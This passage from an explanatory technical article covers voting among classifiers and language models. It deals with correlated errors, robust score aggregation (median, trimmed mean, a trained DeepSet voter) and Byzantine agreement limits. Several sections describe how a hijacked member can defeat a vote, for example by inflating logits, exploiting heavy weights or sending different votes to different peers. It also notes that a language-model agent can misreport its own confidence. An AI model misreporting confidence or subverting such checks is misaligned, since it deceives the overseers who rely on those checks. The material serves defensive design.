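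The average combines two very different faults, which can be separated using the published counts. One program failed on 10,469 inputs, which accounts for 218 of the average 387 failures. Since almost nothing else failed along with it, voting removes nearly all of these. The remaining failures mostly involve the same 419 inputs. No vote failed on more than 419 inputs, and the figures fit if 18 of the 48 programs share the fault behind them. At least two of the 18 would then be included in 5,406 of the 17,296 votes, giving an average of 131 failures, exactly as reported. Voting does little about this shared fault, which contributes 157 failures to the average single program and 131 to the average vote.

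That mistake occurs where the specification requires a program to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs compute the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. When the points are almost in a line, the circle through them is enormous, while the smallest one around them is hardly wider than the distance between the outer two. Programs in all three languages and from several agents contain this error. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, which is indeed ambiguous about measuring angles. But the circle error is a mistake in geometry, and a clearer specification might not have prevented it.

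Writing the programs in different languages did not help much either. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

### How much of the possible gain a vote delivers

A vote's accuracy depends on how good its members are as well as on how their errors overlap. To isolate the effect of the overlap, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, define *redundancy effectiveness* as

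The fraction of voting's benefit that remains when members share mistakes is the reliability of the vote minus the average reliability of its members, divided by what that difference would be if failures were independent.

A value of 1 means that the vote improves on its average member by as much as it would if the members made mistakes independently. At 0 the vote does no better than its average member, and below 0 it does worse. For the traffic-sign networks, the formula for d gives a gain of about one percentage point out of a possible five, or an effectiveness of about 0.2.

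Nogueira and colleagues had twelve language models write programs in five languages to solve 224 programming-contest problems, with three styles of prompt. They discarded every program that failed any of three basic tests, about 41 percent of the total. Of the remaining programs, 88 percent solved their problem completely. Voting among three programs raised this to 90 percent, with an effectiveness of 0.43, and voting among five raised it to 91 percent, with an effectiveness of 0.44.

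The choice of model mattered most. Effectiveness was 0.27 when all three programs came from one model and 0.44 when they came from at least two. Mixing programming languages raised it from 0.37 to 0.44, and mixing prompts raised it only from 0.41 to 0.44. The least correlated pair of models, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached 0.59 in votes among three programs and 0.69 among five, so it helps to choose models by how their failures overlap.

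Even so, no combination beat the best single model. The most reliable pair, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, solved 97 percent of problems by voting, while GPT-OSS alone solved 98 percent. If ordinary mistakes are the only concern, a designer who knows which member is best may do better to use it alone. The others are still needed if the best member might be hijacked.

The independence baseline in this study treats all tests of a problem as equally hard. The gap between 0.43 and 1 therefore includes the effect that Eckhardt and Lee described, and it doesn't imply that the models have learned from each other or from the same text. On the tests for unusual or extreme inputs, the share of program pairs with significantly more joint failures than expected by chance rose from 66 to 72 percent. This is unwelcome because designers most want a second opinion on unusual inputs.

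Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 of the faulty programs. On one problem, most of the 34 partly correct programs had the same flaw, even though the 34 failed in 16 different patterns. The task depended on how values were arranged on a grid, but the flawed programs used only overall quantities such as the grid's dimensions. Programs whose failures overlap little on one set of tests can thus share a weakness that other inputs would expose. The same could happen with classifiers, because a measured d describes the members only on the pictures in the test set.

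### Language models that agree and are wrong

Language models can also vote directly by sorting statements into categories. In a study published in *Scientific Reports*, researchers at HSE University in St Petersburg tested whether agreement among such models is a good sign that they are right. They gave ten models 108 health claims in Russian and English, on topics such as vaccination and vitamins, and asked them to label each claim true, false or disputed. According to Naked Science's *Ученые из России обнаружили систематические ошибки ИИ при проверке медицинской информации*, the three strongest models agreed on 90 of the claims, but their joint verdict differed from that of the medical experts in 31 percent of these cases.

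This result depends heavily on the scoring, which counted "disputed" as a verdict and not as an abstention. The models called almost 60 percent of claims disputed, while the experts did so for only 26 percent. An outside commentator in the magazine Эксперт reports 28 wrong joint verdicts, which fits the 31 percent, and adds that in 26 of them the models called a claim disputed when the experts had called it true or false. One example is the claim that rosehip tea raises blood sugar, which the experts rated false but the models rated disputed because people might add sugar or honey.

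Almost all of these errors would become abstentions if a voter treated "disputed" as no answer. Naked Science reports that the models were right 87 to 96 percent of the time when they chose a definite verdict. So the study is weak evidence that language models share false medical beliefs, and much better evidence that they share a habit of hedging. A vote can't correct this habit because the members err in the same direction.

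In this test, a vote among three models was right on 73 of 108 claims (67.6 percent), about the same as one consistent model. If the vote used the three strongest models, it was right on 62 of the 90 claims on which they agreed (69 percent) and 11 of the 18 on which they split (61 percent). A unanimous vote would then have been only slightly better evidence than a split one.

Errors also overlap on questions with undisputed answers. *Benchmarking the performance of large language models on medical genetics questions* tested three models on 233 examination questions. ChatGPT-5.1 got 5 wrong, Claude Opus 4.5 got 8 wrong and Gemini 3 Pro got 9 wrong. The study concludes that their error patterns differ significantly, but its own statistics suggest that ChatGPT's errors mostly overlap with those of the other two. It compares the models with McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that one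 model got right and the other got wrong. The reported p-values, 0.375 against Claude and 0.219 against Gemini, match the exact form of the test only if ChatGPT shared four of its five errors with each of the other models. If the models' errors were independent, it would have shared about 0.2 errors with each on average. All three models must therefore have missed at least three of the same questions. Five errors are too few for a reliable estimate of d, but a vote could correct few of them.

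In another medical test, the models differed widely on the hard questions. *ИИ-модели проверили на медицинских рекомендациях (2026)* describes an Israeli study in which six models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI judged whether patients needed a test or treatment. They recommended an unnecessary one in 5.4 percent of cases. Most of these errors concerned thyroid ultrasound and routine electrocardiograms, and medical associations themselves disagree about small thyroid nodules. In the same contested situations, one model recommended the unnecessary test less than 10 percent of the time and another 80 percent of the time. How well a vote did on these questions would depend on which of these two models most of its members resembled, and that can't be determined from the 5.4 percent average.

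Counting models can also exaggerate the number of separate opinions. *AI-assisted assessment of the IFSO consensus on obesity management medications* gave 31 expert statements to eleven language models but did not treat the models as eleven independent samples, because several came from the same model families or had overlapping training text. For instance, Microsoft Copilot is related to GPT-4, and another of the eleven was also based on GPT-4.

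### Which kinds of variety reduce the overlap

Machida's *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability* compares several ways of making classifiers differ. The starting point was a small convolutional network, which looks for local patterns in an image. It misread 109 of 10,000 handwritten digits. Machida paired it with models built by other algorithms (a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and a support vector machine, which draws boundaries between categories), with other network architectures, and with the same network reading an altered copy of the image. The table gives the overlaps derived from the published results.

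| Paired with | Its own errors | Errors shared with the original network | Share of the original's 109 errors | Share of the larger error count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 293 | 82 | 75% | 28% |
| Support vector machine | 296 | 73 | 67% | 25% |
| Network without convolution | 155 | 56 | 51% | 36% |
| Deeper convolutional network | 89 | 46 | 42% | 42% |
| Same network, shifted picture | 393 | 70 | 64% | 18% |
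| Same network, rotated picture | 691 | 76 | 70% | 11% |
| Same network, added noise | 128 | 93 | 85% | 73% |

Added noise was the worst partner in both of the last two columns, but the columns rank the other options quite differently. Dividing by the larger error count, as Wen and colleagues do, makes the rotated picture look like the most independent partner, at 11 percent, mainly because rotation causes hundreds of new errors. Of the 109 digits that the original network misread, the rotated copy still got 70 percent wrong. By that measure, the other architectures were the best partners. When members differ much in accuracy, a value of d means little unless its source explains how it was calculated.

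Noise has the advantage of needing no second model, and Machida recommends trying changed inputs before building more models. On traffic signs, however, changing the inputs caused a lot of disagreement. When the same network read the original, shifted, rotated and noisy versions of 45 stop signs, all four readings were correct for only 29 percent of the signs, and the extra versions corrected none of the three signs it had misread in the original images.

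Less overlap in errors does not guarantee a better vote. The original network misread 109 digits alone, but 193 when it voted with the random forest and the support vector machine. The other two members corrected 20 of its errors but outvoted it on 104 digits that it had read correctly. Machida derives from this that a vote among three beats its best member only if that member is the only one wrong more often than it is the only one right.

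The next table applies the counts underlying the condition to the four votes that can be reconstructed from the study. The traffic-sign test set has 2,520 Belgian pictures.

| Members of the vote | Best member's errors | Average member's errors | Errors of the vote | Expected if independent | Redundancy effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three algorithms, digits | 109 | 233 | 193 | 15 | 0.18 |
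| Three network architectures, digits | 89 | 118 | 90 | 4 | 0.24 |
| Three algorithms, traffic signs | 130 | 266 | 230 | 73 | 0.19 |
| Three network architectures, traffic signs | 130 | 178 | 149 | 35 | 0.20 |

Every vote beat its average member but none beat its best, so voting is useful when nobody knows in advance which member will be best. The effectiveness is close to 0.2 throughout, about the same as the estimate for Wen and colleagues' networks and less than half the figure for the programs that language models wrote. These are small models on fairly easy tasks, so the exact value may not hold for a modern perception system, but planning for a much higher value without measuring it would be optimistic.

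Machida varied neither the training data nor the sensor. Separate training data would let members learn different things, but designers usually want each member to learn from all the data available. A different kind of sensor changes which inputs are hard, which is what Littlewood and Miller's negative covariance requires. A lidar, which measures distances with laser light, works as well at night, when a camera may have trouble, as it does by day. But it is poor at reading the number printed on a flat sign, so it can more easily help detect an object than tell a speed limit of 50 from one of 80.

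## Combining confidence scores instead of votes

A plain vote counts a classifier's choice of "stop" the same whether its score for that label is just above the others or close to 1. Averaging the scores takes this difference into account, and sometimes gives the right label when the vote doesn't. Suppose that one classifier gives the right label 0.95, while two others give it 0.45 and the same wrong label 0.55. The wrong label wins the vote 2–1, but the right one has the higher average, 0.62 to 0.38. However, averaging is vulnerable to a compromised member because it can report any confidence score, as can a language-model agent that reports its own confidence.

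### What averaging exposes

In the car with three sign classifiers, the two healthy models gave "stop" scores of 0.70 and 0.55. Suppose they gave "speed limit 50" scores of 0.20 and 0.30, while the corrupted model gave it 0.98 and gave "stop" 0.01. The averages are then 0.42 for "stop" and 0.49 for "speed limit 50", so averaging would not stop the car, although the plain vote did.

If the scores are probabilities, a compromised member can do only limited damage. A member's lead for one label over another is its score for the first minus its score for the second, so it lies between −1 and 1. One member can therefore change the sum of the leads by at most 2, and the average lead by at most 2/n. If the winner's average lead over every other label exceeds 2f/n before tampering, f compromised members cannot change the winner. This is the vote-gap rule divided by n, and the voter can apply it in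 the same way to the scores it receives.

The condition is harder to meet than the one for votes, because healthy members seldom give all their weight to one label. If every attacker puts all its weight on the wrong label, the healthy members' leads must add up to more than f. With two attackers among five members, the three healthy ones need an average lead above two thirds, for example 0.84 against 0.16. In a plain vote, those three would only need to score the right label slightly higher than any other.

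No such limit applies to *logits*, the raw scores that many classifiers compute before converting them into probabilities. If the voter averages logits, one compromised member can report a million for "speed limit 50" and decide the result. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) proves a general result for computers that train a model together by sending a central server gradients, the vectors that indicate how to adjust the model. No linear combination of these vectors, including their average, withstands even one Byzantine computer.

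In *Robust Federated Inference*, Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2025) tested CoPur, an earlier defence that tries to reconstruct the untampered logits. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories, CoPur's accuracy fell almost to that of random guessing when they either multiplied the hostile logits by 16 or raised the number of attackers from one to four. A voter can prevent this kind of scaling by accepting only valid probabilities, but it has to check them itself because it can't rely on a compromised member to do so.

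### The median and the trimmed mean

Two old statistical methods limit the damage further by ignoring extreme values. Both handle each label separately, so researchers call them "coordinate-wise". The *median* is the middle score for a label. The *trimmed mean* drops the f highest and f lowest scores and averages the rest. The table applies both methods to five members, one of which is compromised, so the trimmed mean drops one score at each end.

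| | Stop | Speed limit 50 | Give way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Member 2 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Member 3 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Member 4 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Member 5 (compromised) | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Average of all five | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| Median | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.12 |

In the "stop" column, the sorted scores are 0.00, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.70, so the median is 0.50. The trimmed mean drops 0.00 and 0.70 and averages the other three, which also gives 0.50. In the next column, it drops 0.20 and the attacker's 1.00. The plain average picks "speed limit 50", while the median and trimmed mean pick "stop", as do all four healthy members. The median or trimmed-mean scores may not add up to 1 across the classes, but this doesn't matter if the voter only picks the class with the largest score.

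The trimmed mean stays within the range of the healthy scores as long as there are no more than f attackers, the number the designer allowed for. If a hostile score survives the trimming, the voter has dropped f scores at least as high. At most f − 1 of those can come from the other attackers, so at least one is healthy. The same holds at the lower end. *Communication-efficient Byzantine-robust distributed learning with statistical guarantee* (2021) defines the trimmed mean using a share of the members, which must be below one half, instead of a number. When n = 2f + 1, trimming leaves only the median.

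The trimmed mean and the median were first used in machine learning to combine gradients. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) shows that the trimmed mean's error rate is essentially the best possible in that setting, and that the median's error rate is slightly worse but holds under weaker assumptions.

A combined value can fall within the range of the honest values and still be wrong. In an example from *Fall of Empires* (2019), three honest computers send the values −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two hostile ones send −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1. An honest computer sent that value, but its sign is opposite to that of the honest average, so the model moves in the wrong direction.

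When an odd number of classifiers choose between two labels, taking the median of their scores always gives the same result as a plain vote, because the median score for a label is above one half exactly when most members prefer that label. The median therefore discards the confidence that was the reason for using scores. It can differ from a vote only when there are more than two labels.

### A good average can still pick the wrong label

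Dhasade and colleagues study a setting in which n organisations keep their own models and a central server sends every query to all of them. On each query, up to f of the n replies can be arbitrary probabilities, where f is less than n/2. The compromised members are unknown and may change between queries, so the server cannot learn from past disagreements. Dhasade and colleagues count an input as a success only if no choice of attackers and hostile scores would produce a wrong label.

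A rule for combining scores can be compared with a reference, such as the plain average of the untampered scores. The rule's error rate under attack is at most the reference's error rate plus the *robustness gap*, the share of inputs on which tampering could make the two disagree. If the gap is small, attackers can add few errors to those the members already make.

To bound the gap, Dhasade and colleagues use a definition of robust averaging from *Fixing by Mixing* (2023). Take any n vectors and any group S of n − f of them, since any such group might be the healthy one. A rule is (f, κ)-robust if its output R always satisfies

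‖R − average of S‖² ≤ κ × (mean squared distance of the vectors in S from their average).

The number κ is the *robustness coefficient*, and smaller is better. If the healthy members agree perfectly, the right side is zero and the rule must return their common answer. For the coordinate-wise trimmed mean,

κ = 6f/(n − 2f) × (1 + f/(n − 2f)).

The coordinate-wise median also qualifies, as does the *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors.

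However, a small distance does not guarantee that a classifier outputs the right label. In a counterexample from Dhasade and colleagues, with its free parameter set to 0.01, three healthy members have the scores (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0.50, 0.47, 0.03). Their average is (0.50, 0.49, 0.01), so the first label wins. The second label wins with the vector (0.49, 0.50, 0.01), which is only 0.014 away. The example involves no attack and shows only that a bound on distance cannot determine the label when the top two scores are nearly equal.

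Their first theorem therefore adds a condition on the *margin*, the highest score in the untampered average minus the second highest. It also needs a measure of how much the members differ. For each label, take the standard deviation of all n untampered scores. The largest of these is the *dissimilarity* σ. The trimmed mean is certain to pick the same label as the untampered average if

margin > 2 × (√(κn/(n − f)) + √(f/(n − f))) × σ.

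The robustness gap is at most the share of inputs that fail this test. In the proof, the first square root limits how far the trimmed mean can be from the average of the healthy members, and the second limits how far that average can be from the average of all n members before tampering. The factor of 2 appears because the leading label stays in front if every score moves by less than half the margin.

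With 17 members and four attackers, κ = (24/9) × (13/9), or about 3.85. The square roots are 2.24 and 0.55, so the margin must exceed about 5.6 times the dissimilarity. If the scores have a standard deviation σ of 0.10, the leading label must be ahead by 0.56. A margin cannot exceed 1, so the theorem gives no protection when σ is above 0.18. With 17 members, the multiple is 1.8 for one attacker and 59 for eight, the most the setting allows.

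These requirements are demanding compared with the simpler rule for plain averages. With the same 17 members and four attackers, a plain average is safe whenever its untampered margin exceeds 2f/n, or 0.47, however much the members differ. The theorem improves on this only if σ is below about 0.084. The voter also cannot check the theorem's condition on a live input, because the condition depends on the untampered scores.

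The result can withstand an attack even when the condition fails. Suppose there are two labels, and nine of the 17 members give the right one 1.0 while the other eight give it 0.6. The margin is 0.62 and σ is 0.20, so the theorem would require a margin of 1.12, which is impossible. Yet every healthy score for the right label is at least 0.6, and the trimmed mean stays within the range of healthy scores, so no four attackers can change the result.

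### Diversity has a price

Members that differ can correct one another's mistakes, but the theorem's guarantee weakens as they differ more. Seventeen identical models have a dissimilarity of zero, and the trimmed mean returns their common answer even if eight of them are hijacked, but identical models also make the same mistakes. The guarantee covers only agreement with the untampered average, whether or not that average is right.

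The conflict is less severe if diverse members differ mainly on hard pictures. Two good networks of different designs should both be nearly certain about a clear stop sign, which makes σ small and the margin large. They may disagree about a foggy one, where a second opinion is most useful but the guarantee is weakest. An attacker who can wait for fog can therefore attack when the guarantee is weakest.

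Dhasade and colleagues varied how unevenly they divided the training pictures among 17 members. On CIFAR-100, a collection with a hundred categories, they measured the accuracy of the trimmed mean under the worst of six attacks by four members. The accuracy was 54.1 percent when the division was fairly even, 44.9 percent when it was less even and 32.5 percent when it was very uneven. These figures fit the theorem, but they don't isolate the effect of diversity, because a network that sees few examples of some categories is also less accurate on its own.

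### Training the voter

Dhasade and colleagues then replace the fixed rule with a neural network that reads all n score vectors and outputs a label. To make it robust, they train it on scores that attackers have changed. The number of possible attacker selections makes this training difficult. There are 61,489 ways to pick up to four attackers out of 17 if order matters, and an ordinary network would have to learn that order is irrelevant.

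Dhasade and colleagues use DeepSet, a type of network whose output does not depend on the order of its inputs. One small network transforms each member's scores, the voter averages the results, and a second small network turns the average into scores for the labels. There are 3,213 possible groups of attackers, and each training step samples 300 of them. For each group, the program starts from random hostile scores and adjusts them in 50 small steps to increase the voter's error, while keeping them valid probabilities. The program then trains the network on the most damaging result. When the voter is in use, a trimmed mean replaces the average between the two small networks. The researchers call this version DeepSet-TM and prove a condition for it like the one for the trimmed mean, with an extra factor for how strongly the two networks can amplify a change.

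They tested it with 17 members on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and AG-News, a collection of news articles to sort by topic. All members had the same architecture within each task and differed only in their training data. Four of them attacked in one of six ways. The simplest attack inverts the attacker's own scores. Two others back the most plausible wrong label, one based on the attacker's own scores and the other on the voter's output. A fourth backs the label that the voter ranks as least likely, and a fifth backs the label least similar to the current winner. The sixth, a *gradient search*, uses full knowledge of the voter to look for the most damaging scores. The table gives the accuracy under whichever attack did the most harm, with the training data divided at the middle level of unevenness.

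| Rule | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AG-News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 24.6% | 39.3% | 54.9% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 27.8% | 41.7% | 53.2% |
| Geometric median | 25.4% | 39.0% | 52.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.2% | 44.9% | 55.3% |
| DeepSet-TM | 48.2% | 49.6% | 77.5% |

DeepSet-TM beats the best fixed rule by 20.4, 4.7 and 22.2 points. In the other rows, the fixed robust rules are hardly better than a plain average, and sometimes worse. These rules come from research on gradients, where a hostile value can be enormous. Probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, which limits what an attacker can send and leaves less for trimming to remove.

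Most of DeepSet-TM's lead comes from the gradient search, the same kind of attack used in its training. Excluding that attack, its worst-case leads in the published results are only 2.1 points on CIFAR-10, 1.4 on CIFAR-100 and 3.4 on AG-News, all over the coordinate-wise median. With the most uneven division of the data, DeepSet-TM leads by 4.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 6.0 on CIFAR-100, but trails the geometric median by 3.1 points on AG-News.

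The search also seems to miss the most damaging scores. On AG-News, DeepSet-TM kept 83.2 percent accuracy against it, but 77.5 percent against the attackers that backed the label least similar to the winner. A perfect search would do at least as much harm as those attackers, because it could choose the same scores, so the true worst case may be lower than 77.5 percent. Dhasade and colleagues gave the attackers up to three times as many search steps as in training, with almost no effect, but this is weak evidence of robustness because the extra steps used the same imperfect search.

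They left the gradient search out of their *ablation*, a test that removes parts of a system to see what each contributes, because including it would favour the versions trained against it. With 17 members and four attackers on CIFAR-10, the bare DeepSet network kept 46.0 percent accuracy in the worst case. The trimmed mean raised this to 47.0 percent, training against attacks to 48.6, and both together to 51.4. On AG-News the whole range was 76.4 to 77.5 percent, less than the variation between runs. On CIFAR-100 the trimmed mean alone raised accuracy from 47.4 to 67.0 percent, and adding the training raised it only to 68.0. (The figures for CIFAR-100 are identical to those listed elsewhere for a more even division of the data, so they probably belong to that setting.)

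Training against attacks also takes longer, about an hour and a half on CIFAR-10 compared with one minute without it. This is acceptable because it only has to be done once. The more lasting problem is that a trained voter is itself a neural network, which makes it harder to justify trusting it.

### Giving better members more weight

A simpler way to use knowledge about the members is to give each one's vote a fixed weight. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, start from a result that Nitzan and Paroush published in 1982. For two equally common labels and members that err independently at known rates, the most accurate rule gives a member with accuracy a the weight

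log(a/(1 − a)),

the logarithm of its odds of being right. An accuracy of 0.9 earns a weight of 2.20, an accuracy of one half earns nothing, and a member that is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so the voter reverses its votes.

The proof in *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) pairs every pattern of right and wrong members with its opposite. When members 1 and 2 vote for one label and member 3 for the other, either the first two are right and the third is wrong, or the reverse. The combined vote should go to the label with the more probable explanation. If the members are independent, the probability of each explanation is the product of the members' individual probabilities, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms.

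Suppose that three members have accuracies of 95, 80 and 80 percent. Their weights are 2.94, 1.39 and 1.39, so the best member outweighs the other two together. If the two weaker members are instead right 85 percent of the time, their combined weight is 3.47 and they outweigh the best. With three members and two labels, either one member determines every result or the weighted vote is the same as a plain majority vote. For Wen and colleagues' three traffic-sign networks, whose accuracies are close together, the weights would change nothing.

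Berend and Kontorovich also show that the best rule's error rate is at most e^(−Φ/2), where Φ is the sum of (a − ½) times the weight over all members. For five members that are each 90 percent accurate, this bound is 11 percent, while the true error rate is 0.9 percent. The bound is therefore more useful for showing that the error rate approaches zero in large groups than for designing small ones.

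In practice, somebody has to estimate the accuracies, and a member that gets 20 test pictures out of 20 right has an estimated accuracy of 1 and therefore an infinite weight. For small tests, Berend and Kontorovich analyse the weight a − ½ instead, which can't exceed one half. This weight makes poor use of a single outstanding member, but it also limits what that member can do if someone hijacks it. The independence assumption is also a problem, because two nearly identical networks would each receive full weight even though the second adds little information.

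Weights change how many attackers a vote can absorb. A compromised member that moves its vote from the winner to the runner-up shifts the weighted gap by twice its weight, so the winner is safe against any f members only if the

weighted gap > 2 × (sum of the f largest weights).

This is the ordinary vote-gap rule when the weights are equal, but it can be much stricter when they are not. The weights that are best when all members are healthy also let an attacker gain the most by corrupting the strongest member. Suppose one member has 99 percent accuracy and four have 90 percent, with log-odds weights of 4.60 and 2.20 respectively. Protection against one attacker then requires a gap above 9.19. If a single weaker member dissents, the gap is 8.99 and the weighted vote fails the test, whereas a plain 4–1 vote passes. Against two attackers, even a unanimous weighted vote fails, while a unanimous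 plain vote passes.

A fixed weight also doesn't protect against a member that did well in tests but is now failing. *Model Fusion*, by Wu, Rubaiyat and colleagues, addresses this in an early scheme for steering. Three networks each output a steering angle, and the voter averages the angles with weights inversely proportional to past error. Before averaging, it compares every pair of angles. If two networks agree within a tolerance set from earlier tests and the third differs from both, the voter leaves out the third. If all three differ, it reports a double fault.

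The combination's error was about 40 percent lower than the three networks' average on pictures with simulated rain, fog, snow and lighting changes. One network had trouble with snow and another with fog, so the voter often had a clear outlier to drop. The results are preliminary, and the rule has the usual limit of a three-member vote.

### Four voting rules on traffic signs

*Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* compares majority voting, weighted voting, soft voting (averaging the probabilities) and weighted soft voting. The weights depend on how dangerous each network's errors are. A serious error, such as mistaking "speed limit 30" for "speed limit 80", scores 10 points, a minor error scores 1, and confusing a pedestrian crossing with a school crossing scores 0. Each network's weight is inversely proportional to its average score on half of the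 12,630 German test pictures. The weights were 0.573 for EfficientNetB0, 0.301 for VGG16 and 0.126 for AlexNet.

EfficientNetB0's weight of 0.573 is more than half of the total, so the weighted vote always matches its prediction, whatever the other two networks predict. The vote should therefore have scored the same as EfficientNetB0 alone on the other half of the pictures, but the published figures differ. The vote has 97.13 percent accuracy and 16 serious errors, while EfficientNetB0 has 98.13 percent and 17. In a later test on a fresh split of the pictures, the two match, each with 98.16 percent accuracy, 16 serious errors and 25 minor ones.

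The study also tested the rules on altered pictures. The *fast gradient sign method* changes all the pixels in a single step that increases a network's error. *Projected gradient descent* takes several smaller steps, here ten, and is much more effective. The table gives results for the stronger of the two levels of alteration.

| Rule | Accuracy, original pictures | Accuracy, one-step attack | Accuracy, ten-step attack | Serious errors, ten-step attack |
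|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 97.89% | 97.57% | 61.69% | 324 |
| Weighted | 98.16% | 97.78% | 60.86% | 64 |
| Soft | 98.34% | 98.03% | 61.87% | 70 |
| Weighted soft | 98.35% | 98.13% | 62.17% | 48 |

Weighted soft voting classified about 12 more of the 6,315 original pictures correctly than EfficientNetB0 did alone. The ten-step attack lowered every rule's accuracy by more than 36 points, leaving the rules little more than one point apart. The choice of rule mattered far more for the number of serious errors, probably in part because the majority rule used AlexNet's answer when all three networks disagreed. AlexNet was the weakest network and the one most prone to serious errors.

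The study concludes that voting makes recognition much more robust than a single network, but the comparison is unreliable because the single-network and voting tests probably used different altered pictures. EfficientNetB0 was right on 51.1 percent of pictures in its own ten-step test, while the weighted vote, which had matched it on the original pictures, was right on 60.9 percent. The study does not say which network the pictures in the voting test were meant to fool. It may have been AlexNet, whose own results are the same in both tests.

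None of these tests included a hijacked member, but the weights show what one could do. A hijacked AlexNet could shift the lead in the weighted average by at most 0.25. A hijacked EfficientNetB0 could put its full weight of 0.573 on any label, and the other two networks together could not outweigh it under either weighted rule.

The study also tested weights proposed by the language model GPT-4o, which gave EfficientNetB0 only 0.419. These weights produced slightly more serious errors than the risk-based ones in most soft-voting tests. With them, however, the other two networks could outvote a hijacked EfficientNetB0 in a weighted vote whenever they agreed. In a weighted soft vote, they could do so only if their weighted average lead for the right label exceeded 0.72.

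## Agreement when no one can be trusted to count the votes

The voting rules so far rely on a trusted voter that receives every label, but some systems don't have one. A car's classifiers may run on separate computers that each control part of the vehicle, and a group of robots may have to choose a common plan without a central controller. Each member then counts the votes it receives from the others. A compromised member can *equivocate*, or send different votes to different members. Under the most common assumptions, protecting against equivocation requires at least 3f + 1 members instead of 2f + 1.

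### Why three members are too few

Suppose that member A is hijacked, while B reads a sign as "stop" and C misreads it as "speed limit 50". A equivocates, telling B that its vote is "stop" and C that its vote is "speed limit 50". B counts two votes to one for "stop", C counts two to one for "speed limit 50", and one computer brakes while the other drives on. If B and C had read the sign alike, A could not have divided them, because each would have had two matching votes without A's. Equivocation therefore causes harm when the healthy members disagree, and classifiers built to differ will disagree on some pictures.

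B and C could try to catch A by telling each other what it said. Lamport and colleagues show that this fails with three members. They look at how one member passes its vote to the others and set two requirements. Healthy recipients must all use the same value, and if the sender is healthy, that value must be the one it sent. B can then face two situations that look identical:

- A is healthy and votes "stop". C is compromised and tells B that A said "speed limit 50". B must use "stop", because that is what a healthy sender sent.
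- A is compromised. It tells B "stop" and C "speed limit 50", and C truthfully reports what it heard. B has received the same messages as before, so it uses "stop" again.

By the same reasoning, C has to trust what it heard directly in the second situation, so it uses "speed limit 50". B and C are both healthy, yet they use different values. More rounds of messages don't help if the liar keeps its story consistent. (Lamport and colleagues advise readers to be suspicious of this informal argument, because they have seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. They refer to a rigorous proof for this one.)

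The limit for larger groups follows from the three-member case. Suppose some method let six members tolerate two compromised ones. Three computers could then each simulate two of the six, and a single hijacked computer would control only two simulated members. The method would therefore solve the three-member problem, which is impossible. The same argument shows that no group of 3f or fewer members can tolerate f compromised ones.

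Approximate agreement requires just as many members as exact agreement. Lamport and colleagues prove the same limit for generals who only have to attack within ten minutes of each other. A group of networks that each output a steering angle would therefore also need four members to tolerate one that is faulty or hostile, even if slightly different angles were acceptable.

### How a fourth member settles it

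Lamport later recalled that Shostak found a method for four members and Pease generalised it. In the simpler version from 1982, A sends its vote to B, C and D. Each of them tells the other two what it heard, then takes the majority of the three values it holds. If A is healthy and votes "stop" but D lies, B holds "stop" from both A and C and a false value from D, so it uses "stop". If A lies and sends three different labels, the others relay them faithfully, so B, C and D all hold the same three labels. With no majority, they all use the same default.

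The members repeat this for each vote, so every healthy member ends up with the same list of four votes and finds the same winner. This takes 36 messages in all. With seven members and f = 2, they must also exchange reports about reports, and the total rises to 1,092.

In many later protocols, a member acts only after it receives a *quorum*, a required number of matching messages. The quorum can't exceed n − f, because f members may never answer. With four members and f = 1, the quorum is three. Any two groups of three share at least two members, and at least one of those two is healthy. A healthy member never supports two different labels, so two labels can't both reach a quorum.

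With three members, one of which may be compromised, the quorum can only be two. Two quorums may then share only the compromised member, which can support a different label in each. In general, if up to f of n members may be compromised, two quorums of n − f members share at least n − 2f. This overlap is guaranteed to include an uncompromised member only if n − 2f exceeds f, which requires n > 3f.

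### What clocks and signatures change

The 1982 method assumes that every message arrives, that the recipient knows who sent it, and that members notice when a message is missing. Noticing a missing message requires a time limit, after which silence counts as a fault.

If members also sign their messages and nobody can forge a signature, C can no longer misreport what A said, and B and C can show each other A's two contradictory messages. Lamport and colleagues show that the members can then agree on how each one voted, however many are compromised. Outvoting f attackers still requires a majority of healthy members, so the minimum remains 2f + 1 members.

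Signatures don't lower the requirement if messages can take arbitrarily long, as Castro and Liskov (1999) explain in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*. A member has to act after hearing from n − f members, because the other f may be compromised and silent. But the silent members may just be slow, in which case f of those that answered could be compromised. The n − 2f answers from healthy members must outnumber those f, which again gives n > 3f.

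Castro and Liskov consider it dangerous to assume a time limit on message delivery when the system may be under attack. An attacker can delay a healthy member's messages until the others exclude it as faulty, which is generally easier than taking control of it.

*Exact Fault-Tolerant Consensus with Voting Validity* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows that members can also avoid the 3f requirement if they share a channel on which everyone receives the same message, as in some wireless networks, because no member can then send different votes to different recipients. The table assumes that all healthy members vote for the right label.

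| What the members can rely on | Members needed to outvote f compromised ones |
|---|---|
| A trusted voter | 2f + 1 |
| A time limit on messages, no signatures | 3f + 1 |
| A time limit and unforgeable signatures | 2f + 1 |
| A time limit and a channel on which all receive the same message | 2f + 1 |
| Signatures, no time limit | 3f + 1 |

### Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance

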